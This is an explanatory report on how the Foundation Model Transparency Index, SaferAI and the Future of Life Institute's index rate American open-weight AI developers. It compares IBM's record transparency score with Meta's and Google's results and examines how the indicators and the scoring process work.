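# How outside scorecards rate American developers of open-weight AI models

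## What the scorecards rate, and which American companies they cover

Since 2023, research groups and nonprofits have published scorecards rating the companies that build large AI models. Some measure how much a company discloses about its models, and others assess its plans for handling severe risks the models may pose. No regulator issues these scorecards, and a company can refuse to take part.

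Three scorecards cover the largest American developers. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a team at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scores each company on 100 yes-or-no disclosures. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). SaferAI, a nonprofit, gives percentage scores to companies' written risk policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated those of 12 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, gives nine companies letter grades from a panel of seven experts,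 based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

All three scorecards rate both companies that keep their model weights private and companies that release the weights of some or all of their models. Releasing weights changes what there is to disclose and which risks the developer can still control.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training software adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, according to the model card (the developer's own data sheet) quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight developer is a company that lets the public download the weights of at least one of its models. A model is closed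 if people can use it only through the company's own website or a paid connection to its servers or its partners' servers.

Companies often call their open-weight releases "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition, also requires code and a detailed account of the training data, so that someone else could build a comparable model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with such an account. Training code is nearly as rare. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, five had released the weights of their main model, and only one of those five, IBM, had also published code that outsiders could use to train and run it.

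Licences can also keep a model from counting as open source. The OSI's rules say a licence may not discriminate between users or between fields of use, and Lambert reads Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open as doing both. A company that deploys the model and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and every user has to accept a list of permitted uses. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms. Like most of what American companies have released, Muse Spark Open is open-weight but not open-source.

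### What changes once the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, block answers, log exchanges, close accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of these options. It cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded or see what they do with them on their own machines. Anyone with suitable hardware can also train the model further, and undoing its learned habit of refusing dangerous requests may take only modest effort.

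Stelling and colleagues sort the safeguards they look for in a company's policy into three groups. Containment measures stop outsiders from stealing the weights. Deployment measures prevent misuse by training the model to behave safely, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Assurance processes produce evidence that a model is safe where the other measures fall short. Publishing a model's weights makes containment pointless for that model. Whoever runs a copy then decides whether to filter and monitor its use, and may do neither. Of the deployment measures, the developer can still build only the training into the release, and users can undo it with further training.

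Meta acknowledges part of this. According to the model card, it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", and it recommends that anyone who deploys the model add guardrails. These steps are a reasonable response to the missing filters, but they probably protect less well against deliberate retraining, since users are free to change the weights that contain the extra training.

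Not every open model is dangerous. One that cannot help anyone build a weapon stays harmless in that respect even without its safeguards. But the developer of an open model mostly cannot correct a misjudgement after release, as a closed model's developer can, so far more depends on what the developer tested beforehand and on whether outsiders can check those tests.

### Open models, transparent companies and disclosure about risk

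The FMTI team distinguishes "open" from "transparent", which people often use as synonyms. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary that several team members wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), defines a model as open if the public can get its weights, and a company as transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Either can occur without the other. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, its main model in early 2025, but did not release a technical report on it. Writer, a San Francisco company that sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 closed but told the FMTI team what the model had cost to build.

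Transparency covers quite different kinds of information. Among other things, the FMTI rates companies on whether they disclose the amount of computing power used in the final training run, and whether they evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. A company could fully disclose its computing power without ever having tested whether its model helps people make a pathogen. Information about how a company built a model is useful to researchers, copyright holders and business customers. Somebody who worries about misuse needs information about risk, which a high total on a transparency scorecard doesn't guarantee.

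The scorecards that focus on risk start from a company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to write such policies. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has the Frontier AI Framework.

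Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. A risk threshold is the level at which a test result changes what the company does. Wan and colleagues count a company as disclosing thresholds if it makes clear when a risk is unacceptably high (so that it might not release the model), moderately high (so that extra safety screening follows) or low enough for normal use. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal as an if-then rule: if a measure of danger reaches a given level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company must pause development or deployment.

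Meta's framework lists, as one catastrophic outcome, the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network with up-to-date patches and multi-factor logins. A matching evaluation would give the model a test network of that kind and measure how far it got. The framework should already specify what happens if the model compromises the whole network. A company that plans to publish the weights has to run this test before release, ideally on a version without the learned refusals, because someone will make that version anyway.

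### The American open-weight developers

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged the development of open-source and open-weight models, and its primary author, Dean Ball, has also proposed transparency measures as part of AI regulation, as Stanford HAI points out. By late 2026, more American companies had open-weight models than when the FMTI team did its scoring.

Meta is the best known of these companies. It built its reputation on the Llama models and moved to a new family, Muse, in 2026. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), and in October it released those of Muse Spark Open. Lambert calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a considerable margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. Meta keeps a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

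IBM publishes the Granite family of models, aimed at businesses. In late 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a running news digest, listed new Granite models for reading and searching documents, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, publishes the Nemotron models. On 1 December 2026, it announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision and promised the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027.

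Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a line of open-weight models (Gemma, gpt-oss and Phi, respectively) alongside the closed products they sell. xAI has released the weights of older versions of Grok. Amazon joined them with Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for coding and professional work, on the same day as Nvidia's announcement, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). The start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October but had not published the weights when Lambert wrote about it.

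The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases more of what goes into its models than any of these companies. As a matter of policy, it publishes the training data and code of its Olmo models along with the weights.

### Who gets a rating

Each scorecard has its own rule for which companies it includes. In the spring of 2025, the FMTI team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were among those that declined. One company said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company with business customers, and another that its staff were too busy. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason.

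The team compiled its own reports on six companies that had submitted none, including Anthropic and xAI, because it considered them too significant to leave out. It did not do this for Nvidia or Microsoft, so their absence is partly their own choice and partly the team's, and is not evidence of how much either company discloses. Ai2 was ineligible because the team excludes nonprofit and academic developers, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of profit-seeking companies.

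SaferAI's researchers covered the companies that had published a framework as promised in Seoul, including Nvidia and Microsoft but not IBM. The FLI Index covers nine "leading AI companies" from the United States, China and Europe, but not IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon.

| Developer | Open-weight models | FMTI (2025) | SaferAI ratings | FLI Index (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Yes, on Llama 4 (open) | Yes | Yes |
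| IBM | Granite | Yes, on Granite 3.3 (open) | No | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Declined | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Phi | Declined | Yes | No |
| Google | Gemma | Yes, on Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Yes, as Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes, on o3 (closed) | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Ergo | Yes, on Nova Premier (closed) | Yes | No |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Yes, on Grok 3 (closed) | Yes | Yes |
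| Ai2 | Olmo | Excluded as a nonprofit | No | No |

IBM is rated on its disclosures but not on its risk policy, while Nvidia and Microsoft are rated on their risk policies but not on their disclosures. None of the three scorecards allows a direct comparison between IBM and Nvidia, two companies whose AI models are mainly open.

### The flagship rule

Each score in the FMTI column is based on a single flagship model, which the company picks in consultation with the FMTI team. The choice depends on how many resources went into the model, how capable it is and how much it affects society. The cut-off for the 2025 edition was May 2025. Google's flagship was Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's was o3, both closed. The team did not score the two companies' open-weight models, Gemma and gpt-oss, and OpenAI did not release gpt-oss until that August.

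The FMTI's comparison of open and closed developers classifies Google and OpenAI as closed. Only two of the five open developers, IBM and Meta, are American, so any findings about American open-weight developers are based on those two companies.

None of the three scorecards gives Gemma, gpt-oss or Nemotron a score of its own. SaferAI's researchers read only the companies' frameworks and deliberately set aside model cards and research papers, so nothing Nvidia publishes about a particular Nemotron model can change the company's rating. The FLI panel grades each company as a whole.

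The flagship rule could matter even more in a future edition. All three sets of ratings predate Muse Spark Open and Ergo. If the FMTI team applies the same criteria again, it may well treat the closed Muse Wonder as Meta's flagship. Meta would then move to the closed group in the same period that it returned to releasing large open models.

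## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index turns disclosures into a score

A company's FMTI score is the number of indicators, out of 100, on which it has disclosed enough information. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point, with no partial credit.

### The 100 indicators

Wan and colleagues sort the indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model. Twenty of these are about training data, and the rest are about computing power, energy, water, training methods, staff and cost. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model's design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company handles the consequences, including usage statistics and incident reports.

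Only one of the index's 100 indicators covers whether the company has released the model's weights. Meta gets one point for releasing the weights of Llama 4, the same as it gets for publishing its terms of use.

Each indicator has a name, a one-line definition, notes on what counts and a sample answer. The notes make the question specific enough for two people to score it the same way. For the size of the training data, the team asks for amounts in proper units, such as tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), with text, images and audio reported separately. One significant figure is precise enough. The sample answer is 3 trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

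Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the Index, publishes each company's answers with its scores. In the center's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says the training data for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model contains 12 trillion tokens, and the scorers award the point.

### Twenty indicators on risk

Twenty indicators bear directly on risk. Several mention "post-training", the last phase of training, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves.

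| Group | Indicators | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 5 | The risks it considered; the results of risk tests, at release; code and prompts for repeating those tests; the outside bodies that evaluated the model before deployment; the parties it contracted to evaluate risks |
| Model mitigations | 5 | The mitigations it added in post-training; which risk each one addresses; how well they work; code and prompts for repeating those tests; how it protects the weights from theft |
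| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | Rewards for finding flaws; a process for reporting them; its legal stance towards good-faith researchers; security incidents; misuse incidents; work with governments; user feedback |
| Release | 1 | The risk thresholds that affect its decisions |
| Accountability | 2 | Any body that reviews the model before deployment; protection for whistleblowers |

A broader count would add five indicators on "downstream mitigations", such as the protections against attacks that a company offers developers who build on its model.

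For the 2025 edition, the team merged earlier questions about a model's limitations and trustworthiness into the risk group, so a company's list of risks can include biased or unreliable answers as well as help with weapons.

A company earns a point on any of these indicators by disclosing something, whether or not the result is good. For example, "mitigations efficacy" is defined as "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" Suppose two companies each have a model that complies with 60% of dangerous requests before refusal training. One company cuts that to 1%, the other only to 50%, and both publish the result. Both would satisfy the definition, because it sets no minimum effect. It also doesn't require a company to test whether the refusals survive further training by users, which would be the more useful result for an open-weight model.

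IBM earned its point for risk evaluation by listing seven scores from a test called ATTAQ, on which higher is better. The scores ranged from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. The definition sets no pass mark here either, so IBM would presumably have received the same point for much worse scores. None of the seven categories names biological weapons or cyberattacks. The scores are also for Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship for the 2025 edition was Granite 3.3. The point shows that IBM ran some risk tests and published the results, but it doesn't establish that Granite is safe.

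One of the twenty indicators fits open models poorly because it awards a point for describing the security measures that prevent outsiders from copying or releasing the weights without permission. IBM earned four of the five mitigation points, including this one, even though anyone can download its weights. It missed only the point for repeatable tests, which no company earned.

### From a report to a score

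The seven companies that agreed to write reports were Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could ask for up to two more weeks. The team wrote the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI itself, using what these companies had published on their websites, in code repositories, in papers and in filings to regulators.

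The team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for the same information about these six companies. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so team members reviewed everything it found. Wan and colleagues say that no AI system proposed or set any of the published scores.

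Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator, making 1,300 pairs of judgements. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, compared with about 85% in each of the two earlier editions, and discussed the other 138 until they reached a common answer. Two people who guessed at random, but said yes about as often as the real scorers, would agree on a little over half of the pairs, so the much higher figure is good evidence that the notes are clear. It doesn't show that the companies' answers are true, because the scorers judged whether an answer met the criteria, and the paper describes no audit of the facts behind it.

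Next, the team sent all 13 companies their provisional scores, including the six that had written no report. Companies had a week to send a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and video meetings. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team applying its criteria more evenly across companies.

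An average gain of almost ten points is large when the average final score is 41. It is about the same as the gap between Google, at 41, and Meta, at 31, so the order of companies in the middle of the ranking may partly reflect how thoroughly each one replied.

### What earns points

Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much from disclosing how much water it used during training as from publishing the results of its risk tests. Twenty indicators cover risk, the same number as cover training data. A company that disclosed nothing on the risk indicators could still score 80.

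One argument for equal weights is that copyright holders, environmental researchers and people worried about misuse all want different information, and any other weighting would favour one of them. But someone who cares mainly about risk should ignore the total and look at the scores for the groups of risk indicators, which the team also publishes.

Companies can also earn points without providing the requested information. Since 2025 the team has given the point to a developer that says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. A company that trains its model on rented computers, for instance, may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. The team also generally accepts a secrecy clause in a contract as a reason for not disclosing. IBM received the point for disclosing how it compensates data suppliers after telling the team that it pays licence fees to three of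 them and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbids it from disclosing the terms. Under the index's notes, a developer can earn the point on the pay and working conditions of people who produce training data even by saying that it doesn't know.

These exceptions seem reasonable to me as a matter of fairness.

A company can't publish figures it can't get, and once it names the party that has them, other researchers know whom to ask. However, the score then no longer distinguishes a company that published its energy use from one that only named its cloud provider.

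The exceptions matter especially for open-weight developers, because these companies can't see what people do with downloaded copies of their models. Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had both told the team that they lacked key information from the businesses that deploy their models.

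A company can earn some points by disclosing that it did not do something. IBM earned two indicators by stating that it does not train on its customers' data, and three more by stating that it had acquired no new data written by people. Both statements are useful, but a company that hires thousands of people to write training data would have to reveal far more to earn the same five points.

A developer can also earn a point by disclosing less than the indicator's name suggests. The notes for "data replicability" require a developer to list all the training data that outsiders could get from public sources or third parties, but it doesn't have to disclose anything about data it made itself. IBM received the point even though some of the datasets it curated for Granite are not public, so an outsider could not rebuild the full training set.

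Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score also depends considerably on how much work it puts in. Two companies with the same practices could therefore get quite different scores if only one assigned staff to the questionnaire. In 2025, the team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM modelled the format of almost every answer on them.

### Why companies that wrote reports scored higher

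The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. Companies chose whether to write a report, and those willing to disclose more are probably also more willing to write one, so the gap doesn't show how much writing a report raises a company's score.

The team checked this with six indicators that a report can't affect, because a company earns them only if it has already published something anyone could find, such as the weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned the points for its change log and its terms of use. On the other four indicators, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, a wide gap. The reporting companies thus seem to have been more open to begin with.

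Their customers may be part of the reason. Businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, so they have more reason than consumers to demand information. All four companies in the Index that sell mainly to other businesses wrote reports, and three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, took the top three places. The other four companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5, less than the 46 that Anthropic scored without writing one.

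Writing its own report probably does help a company's score somewhat. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Outsiders are unlikely to find a company's internal organisation chart or total training cost on its website. But IBM was the only company to earn all 34 upstream points, so its unusual openness could account for much of the 59%.

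The gains after the companies replied are better evidence, since they compare the same company before and after it engaged with the team. They suggest that taking part adds about ten points, far less than the 29-point gap between the two groups of companies. The effect is also likely to be smaller for risk than for training data and computing power, because all twenty risk indicators are in the model and downstream groups.

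### The 2025 revision and the fall in participation

The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024 and then rewrote most of them. In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators are new, nine are unchanged, and the other 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones.

Many of the changes make points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training. To claim that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, it must publish the code and the prompts. Smaller changes made the notes more precise. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that IBM earned the 2024 point for data size with a figure of 2.5 trillion tokens, and that the notes did not specify which data to count. The 2025 notes exclude data that a developer acquired but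 never trained on.

The team also made the questions easier to answer. For example, companies now list only their five largest sources of each type of data, because hardly any had been willing to list them all. The team added topics that had become important since 2023, including synthetic data (data that AI models generate), whistleblower protection and commitments to governments.

For the first edition, the team relied entirely on information that companies had already made public. For the second, described in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it asked companies for reports, and the companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

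| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The FMTI team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies, and the FMTI team for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average only 21.5. Among the nine companies with scores in both years, the average fell by just five or six points. There were large changes in both directions within this group, with seven companies scoring lower and IBM and Writer rising sharply.

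A company's score can fall because it disclosed less, because the questions became harder, or both. The clearest evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from questions that the team asked in both years. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but disclosed nothing on the subject in 2025. Comparing companies within the 2025 edition is safer than comparing scores across years, although some of those companies wrote reports and others did not.

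That mixture results from falling participation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The team contacted 23 companies in 2025, up from 19, which accounts for some of the drop. But the number of reports also halved, from 14 to seven, and all seven came from companies that had taken part before.

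The next edition may show more openness about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on, and the team wrote its 2025 indicators to match the official template for that summary. Wan and colleagues published their paper on the 2025 edition in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and no newer edition had appeared by October of that year.

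### The team's interests

Kevin Klyman, the paper's second author, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that all scores were final before then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, one of its leads, independently reviewed his contributions. The paper's timeline lists finalising the scores under September to December 2025, but that entry also covers writing the paper and releasing the results, so the scores could still have been final before Klyman joined Google.

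Some of the other authors have had ties to companies the team rated or contacted. Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded Together AI. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. CRFM and its parent institute at Stanford also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which received the highest score in the Index's history. The team says these relationships did not affect the scores.

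Bommasani also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. In the paper, he and his co-authors find that companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. They don't attribute this gap to the code, because it came out too late to have influenced the 2025 scores.

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM publishes IBM's answer, the score and the scorers' reason for it, so readers who suspect that the team was lenient with a partner can check each decision.

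## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found on IBM, Meta and Google

IBM scored a record 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition. Google scored 41, almost exactly the average of 40.69, and Meta scored 31.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
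| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | New |

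These are the final scores. Some passages in the paper by Wan and colleagues contain other figures, such as 28 for Meta and 43 for Anthropic, which probably predate the last round of scoring.

In 2024, IBM scored 64 and Meta scored 60. A year later the gap had grown to 64 points, although both companies had released the weights of their flagship models and written their own reports. IBM leads on nearly every topic, while Meta and Google score low on different topics.

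| Topic | Indicators | IBM | Meta | Google | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 100% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| Data properties | 5 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 9 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| Model information | 4 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks | 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 37% |
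| Release | 8 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Usage data | 5 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 100% | 29% | 43% | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 80% | 40% | 80% | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 75% |

### IBM's record score

IBM missed only five points. Two were for disclosing repeatable tests of mitigations and how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests of its abilities, which no company did. The other three were on usage, the model's impact and the acceptable use policy.

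IBM was the only company to earn the point on six indicators. Three of these points were for naming its data licensors (OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale), releasing training code, and publishing enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Judging by the scores for each topic, the other three were for describing the properties of the training data, where only IBM and Writer earned more than one point out of five. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM said that about 80% of its non-code documents are in English, that 40% of all its documents are about finance and business, and that an outside auditor, Schellman, has direct access to the data.

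Repeatable risk tests are more useful for an open model than for a closed one. Anyone can download Granite, run the tests on it and compare the results with IBM's. Outsiders have to test a closed model through the company's servers and can't be sure which version they are testing.

IBM and Writer were also the only companies to say what their models cost. IBM put the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, and $2 million each for trial runs to choose the training settings, the final run of pre-training (the first and longest phase of training), and post-training. IBM separately reported that the final run took 832,102 chip-hours. At $2 million, that is about $2.40 per chip-hour, a plausible price for renting an AI chip, so the two figures are at least consistent. IBM's figures for computing power, like its risk results, are for Granite 3.0, not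 3.3.

IBM's statement that it had acquired no new data written by people is harder to reconcile with what the company has published elsewhere. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company describes hiring DataForce to collect additional safety data and Defined.ai to supply more varied examples. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because IBM used some of this material to train small add-on modules instead of Granite itself, and the rest may have gone into later models. The scorers can't tell whether they conflict because they don't inspect the training data.

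### Customers and model size as explanations

IBM's own account supports the idea that demand from business customers encourages transparency. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, told IBM Research that the company's pitch has always been "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM also promises to protect customers of its watsonx platform against copyright claims over Granite's output. A company that takes on that liability needs detailed records of its training data anyway, so publishing a summary takes relatively little extra work.

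But having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored 39, including two of the 12 points for data acquisition and one of the nine for computing power.

Another possible explanation is that IBM has less to protect. Its flagship has 8 billion parameters, while the larger of Meta's two Llama 4 models has 400 billion. A competitor would probably gain little from learning how a $10 million model was built. Writer, the other company to disclose its costs, spent only $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues also note that the developers whose models rank highest in outside estimates of training compute disclose the least about that compute.

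There are counterexamples here too. Mistral and Midjourney are far smaller than Google, and neither earned any upstream points. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about the same as IBM reports for Granite, but it gave no figure in 2025.

IBM's high score probably owes something to its small model, which makes disclosure easier, and to its business customers, who give it a commercial reason to disclose. Neither explains why IBM rose by 31 points in a year, because in 2024 it had the same kind of customers and its flagship was trained on about a fifth as much data as the later one. The rise more likely came from the work IBM put into its answers and from the new questionnaire, which included sample answers and gave points for things a company does not do.

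### Why Meta fell from 60 to 31

Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023, at 54, and improved to 60 in 2024. It then lost 29 points in the next edition, eight of them upstream, 13 on the model itself and eight downstream. Meta had written its own report, so the low score can't be attributed to outsiders failing to find information.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces all of Meta's answers and the scorers' reasons. Meta missed 69 points, 50 because it left questions unanswered and 19 because the scorers considered its answers insufficient.

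Some of these 19 answers contained most of what the team wanted. Five were about computing power and energy. Meta reported that training the two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, took 7.38 million chip-hours, but the team wanted the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts this at six operations per active parameter per token. Both models use 17 billion of their parameters for any one token, and Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The total is therefore

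6 × 17 billion × 62 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta also did not get the point for energy, because it gave the power each chip draws (700 watts) but not the total energy used. Multiplying 700 watts by 7.38 million hours gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours. In both cases, Meta had published the figures needed for the calculation but not the result.

Other answers were too vague to be useful. When the team asked Meta which of its own products used the model, the company answered "Meta's Family of Apps".

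Even if the scorers had accepted all 19 answers, Meta would have scored 50, ten points below its 2024 result. The scorers were also lenient on other indicators. Meta earned the point for detecting machine-generated content by pointing to tools that recognise AI-generated audio, although Llama 4 produces only text and code. It earned another point, for protections aimed at business customers, without answering the question, because the scorers accepted something it had written under a different indicator.

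More than half of the indicators were new in 2025, so a missing answer doesn't always mean that Meta withdrew information. But Wan and colleagues identify several things that Meta disclosed in 2024 and not in 2025. In 2024 it said it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while for Llama 4 it named the type of chip but not the number. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the instructions it gives to people who write training data. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful answers its model should avoid in the technical report on Llama 2. It had no such report on Llama 4, which probably explains several of the missing answers.

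Meta published less about Llama 4 than it had about Llama 2, but the team does not say how many of the 29 points Meta lost were due to this and how many were due to stricter questions. Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and lost between two and six points. They may have offset some of the effect by disclosing more, but the new questions alone probably don't account for most of Meta's fall.

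Meta also seems to have put little work into its report. Almost every answer that earned a point quotes or links to something the company had already published. For more than a dozen of the questions Meta left blank, the team would have accepted a statement that it had no such policy or lacked the information. For example, Meta could have earned a point by saying it doesn't know which outside products use its model most, which a developer of open models can truthfully say. Perhaps nobody at Meta took the time, or its lawyers preferred a blank to a public statement that, say, the company has no group that reviews models before deployment.

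### What Meta disclosed about risk

Meta earned one of the five points for risks (20%), for listing the risks it had considered, mainly child safety, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta says that it tested for these risks and found that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it published no figures for those tests. When the scorers asked for results, Meta described how its leadership reviews the remaining risk before approving a release, and they gave no point for that.

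Meta did not name any outside body that tested Llama 4 before release, or any contractor that evaluated its risks. It could also have earned the points by stating that there were none, but it didn't. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone independent tested the model before Meta published the weights, which it could not take back.

Meta earned none of the five points for model mitigations. The team asked for a list of the measures Meta had applied during post-training. Meta replied that it uses "a range of techniques", including the right amount of safety data at each stage, which the scorers found too vague. Meta also pointed to Llama Guard, a separate model that checks what goes into and comes out of Llama. The scorers gave no credit for it here because it isn't part of Llama 4's training, but they counted it under downstream mitigations, where Meta earned four of five points.

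In earlier editions, the team asked more loosely for a description and a demonstration of mitigations, so the narrower question may have lowered Meta's score. But the narrower question is the right one for an open model, because anyone who downloads Llama 4 can leave out Llama Guard. Meta disclosed very little about the safeguards that are harder to remove.

### What Meta still discloses

Stanford CRFM credits Meta with disclosing the amount of its training data and some of its sources, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta also named its web crawler and explained how website owners can block it. It earned points for its risk thresholds and for a programme that pays people who find flaws.

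Wan and colleagues report that Meta was the only large American technology company to disclose anything about the environmental impact of training its flagship, though they evidently don't count IBM in that group. Meta estimated emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the electricity grids where it trained the models. It also gave a figure of zero, which accounts for its clean energy purchases.

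The 1,999 tonnes cover only Scout and Maverick. They exclude emissions from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters, whose outputs Meta used to help train both. Meta still earned the point because the indicator covers the flagship model's final training run.

### Google: detailed policies, few facts about the model

Google's 41 points for Gemini 2.5 come largely from policies and procedures. It earned seven of the eight points for release, four of the five for its acceptable use policy, and all five for downstream mitigations. It earned none of the four for information about the model itself. To earn the first of those four points, a company has to disclose the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. A company that leaves out any of these doesn't get the point, so a score of zero doesn't mean that Google disclosed nothing about Gemini.

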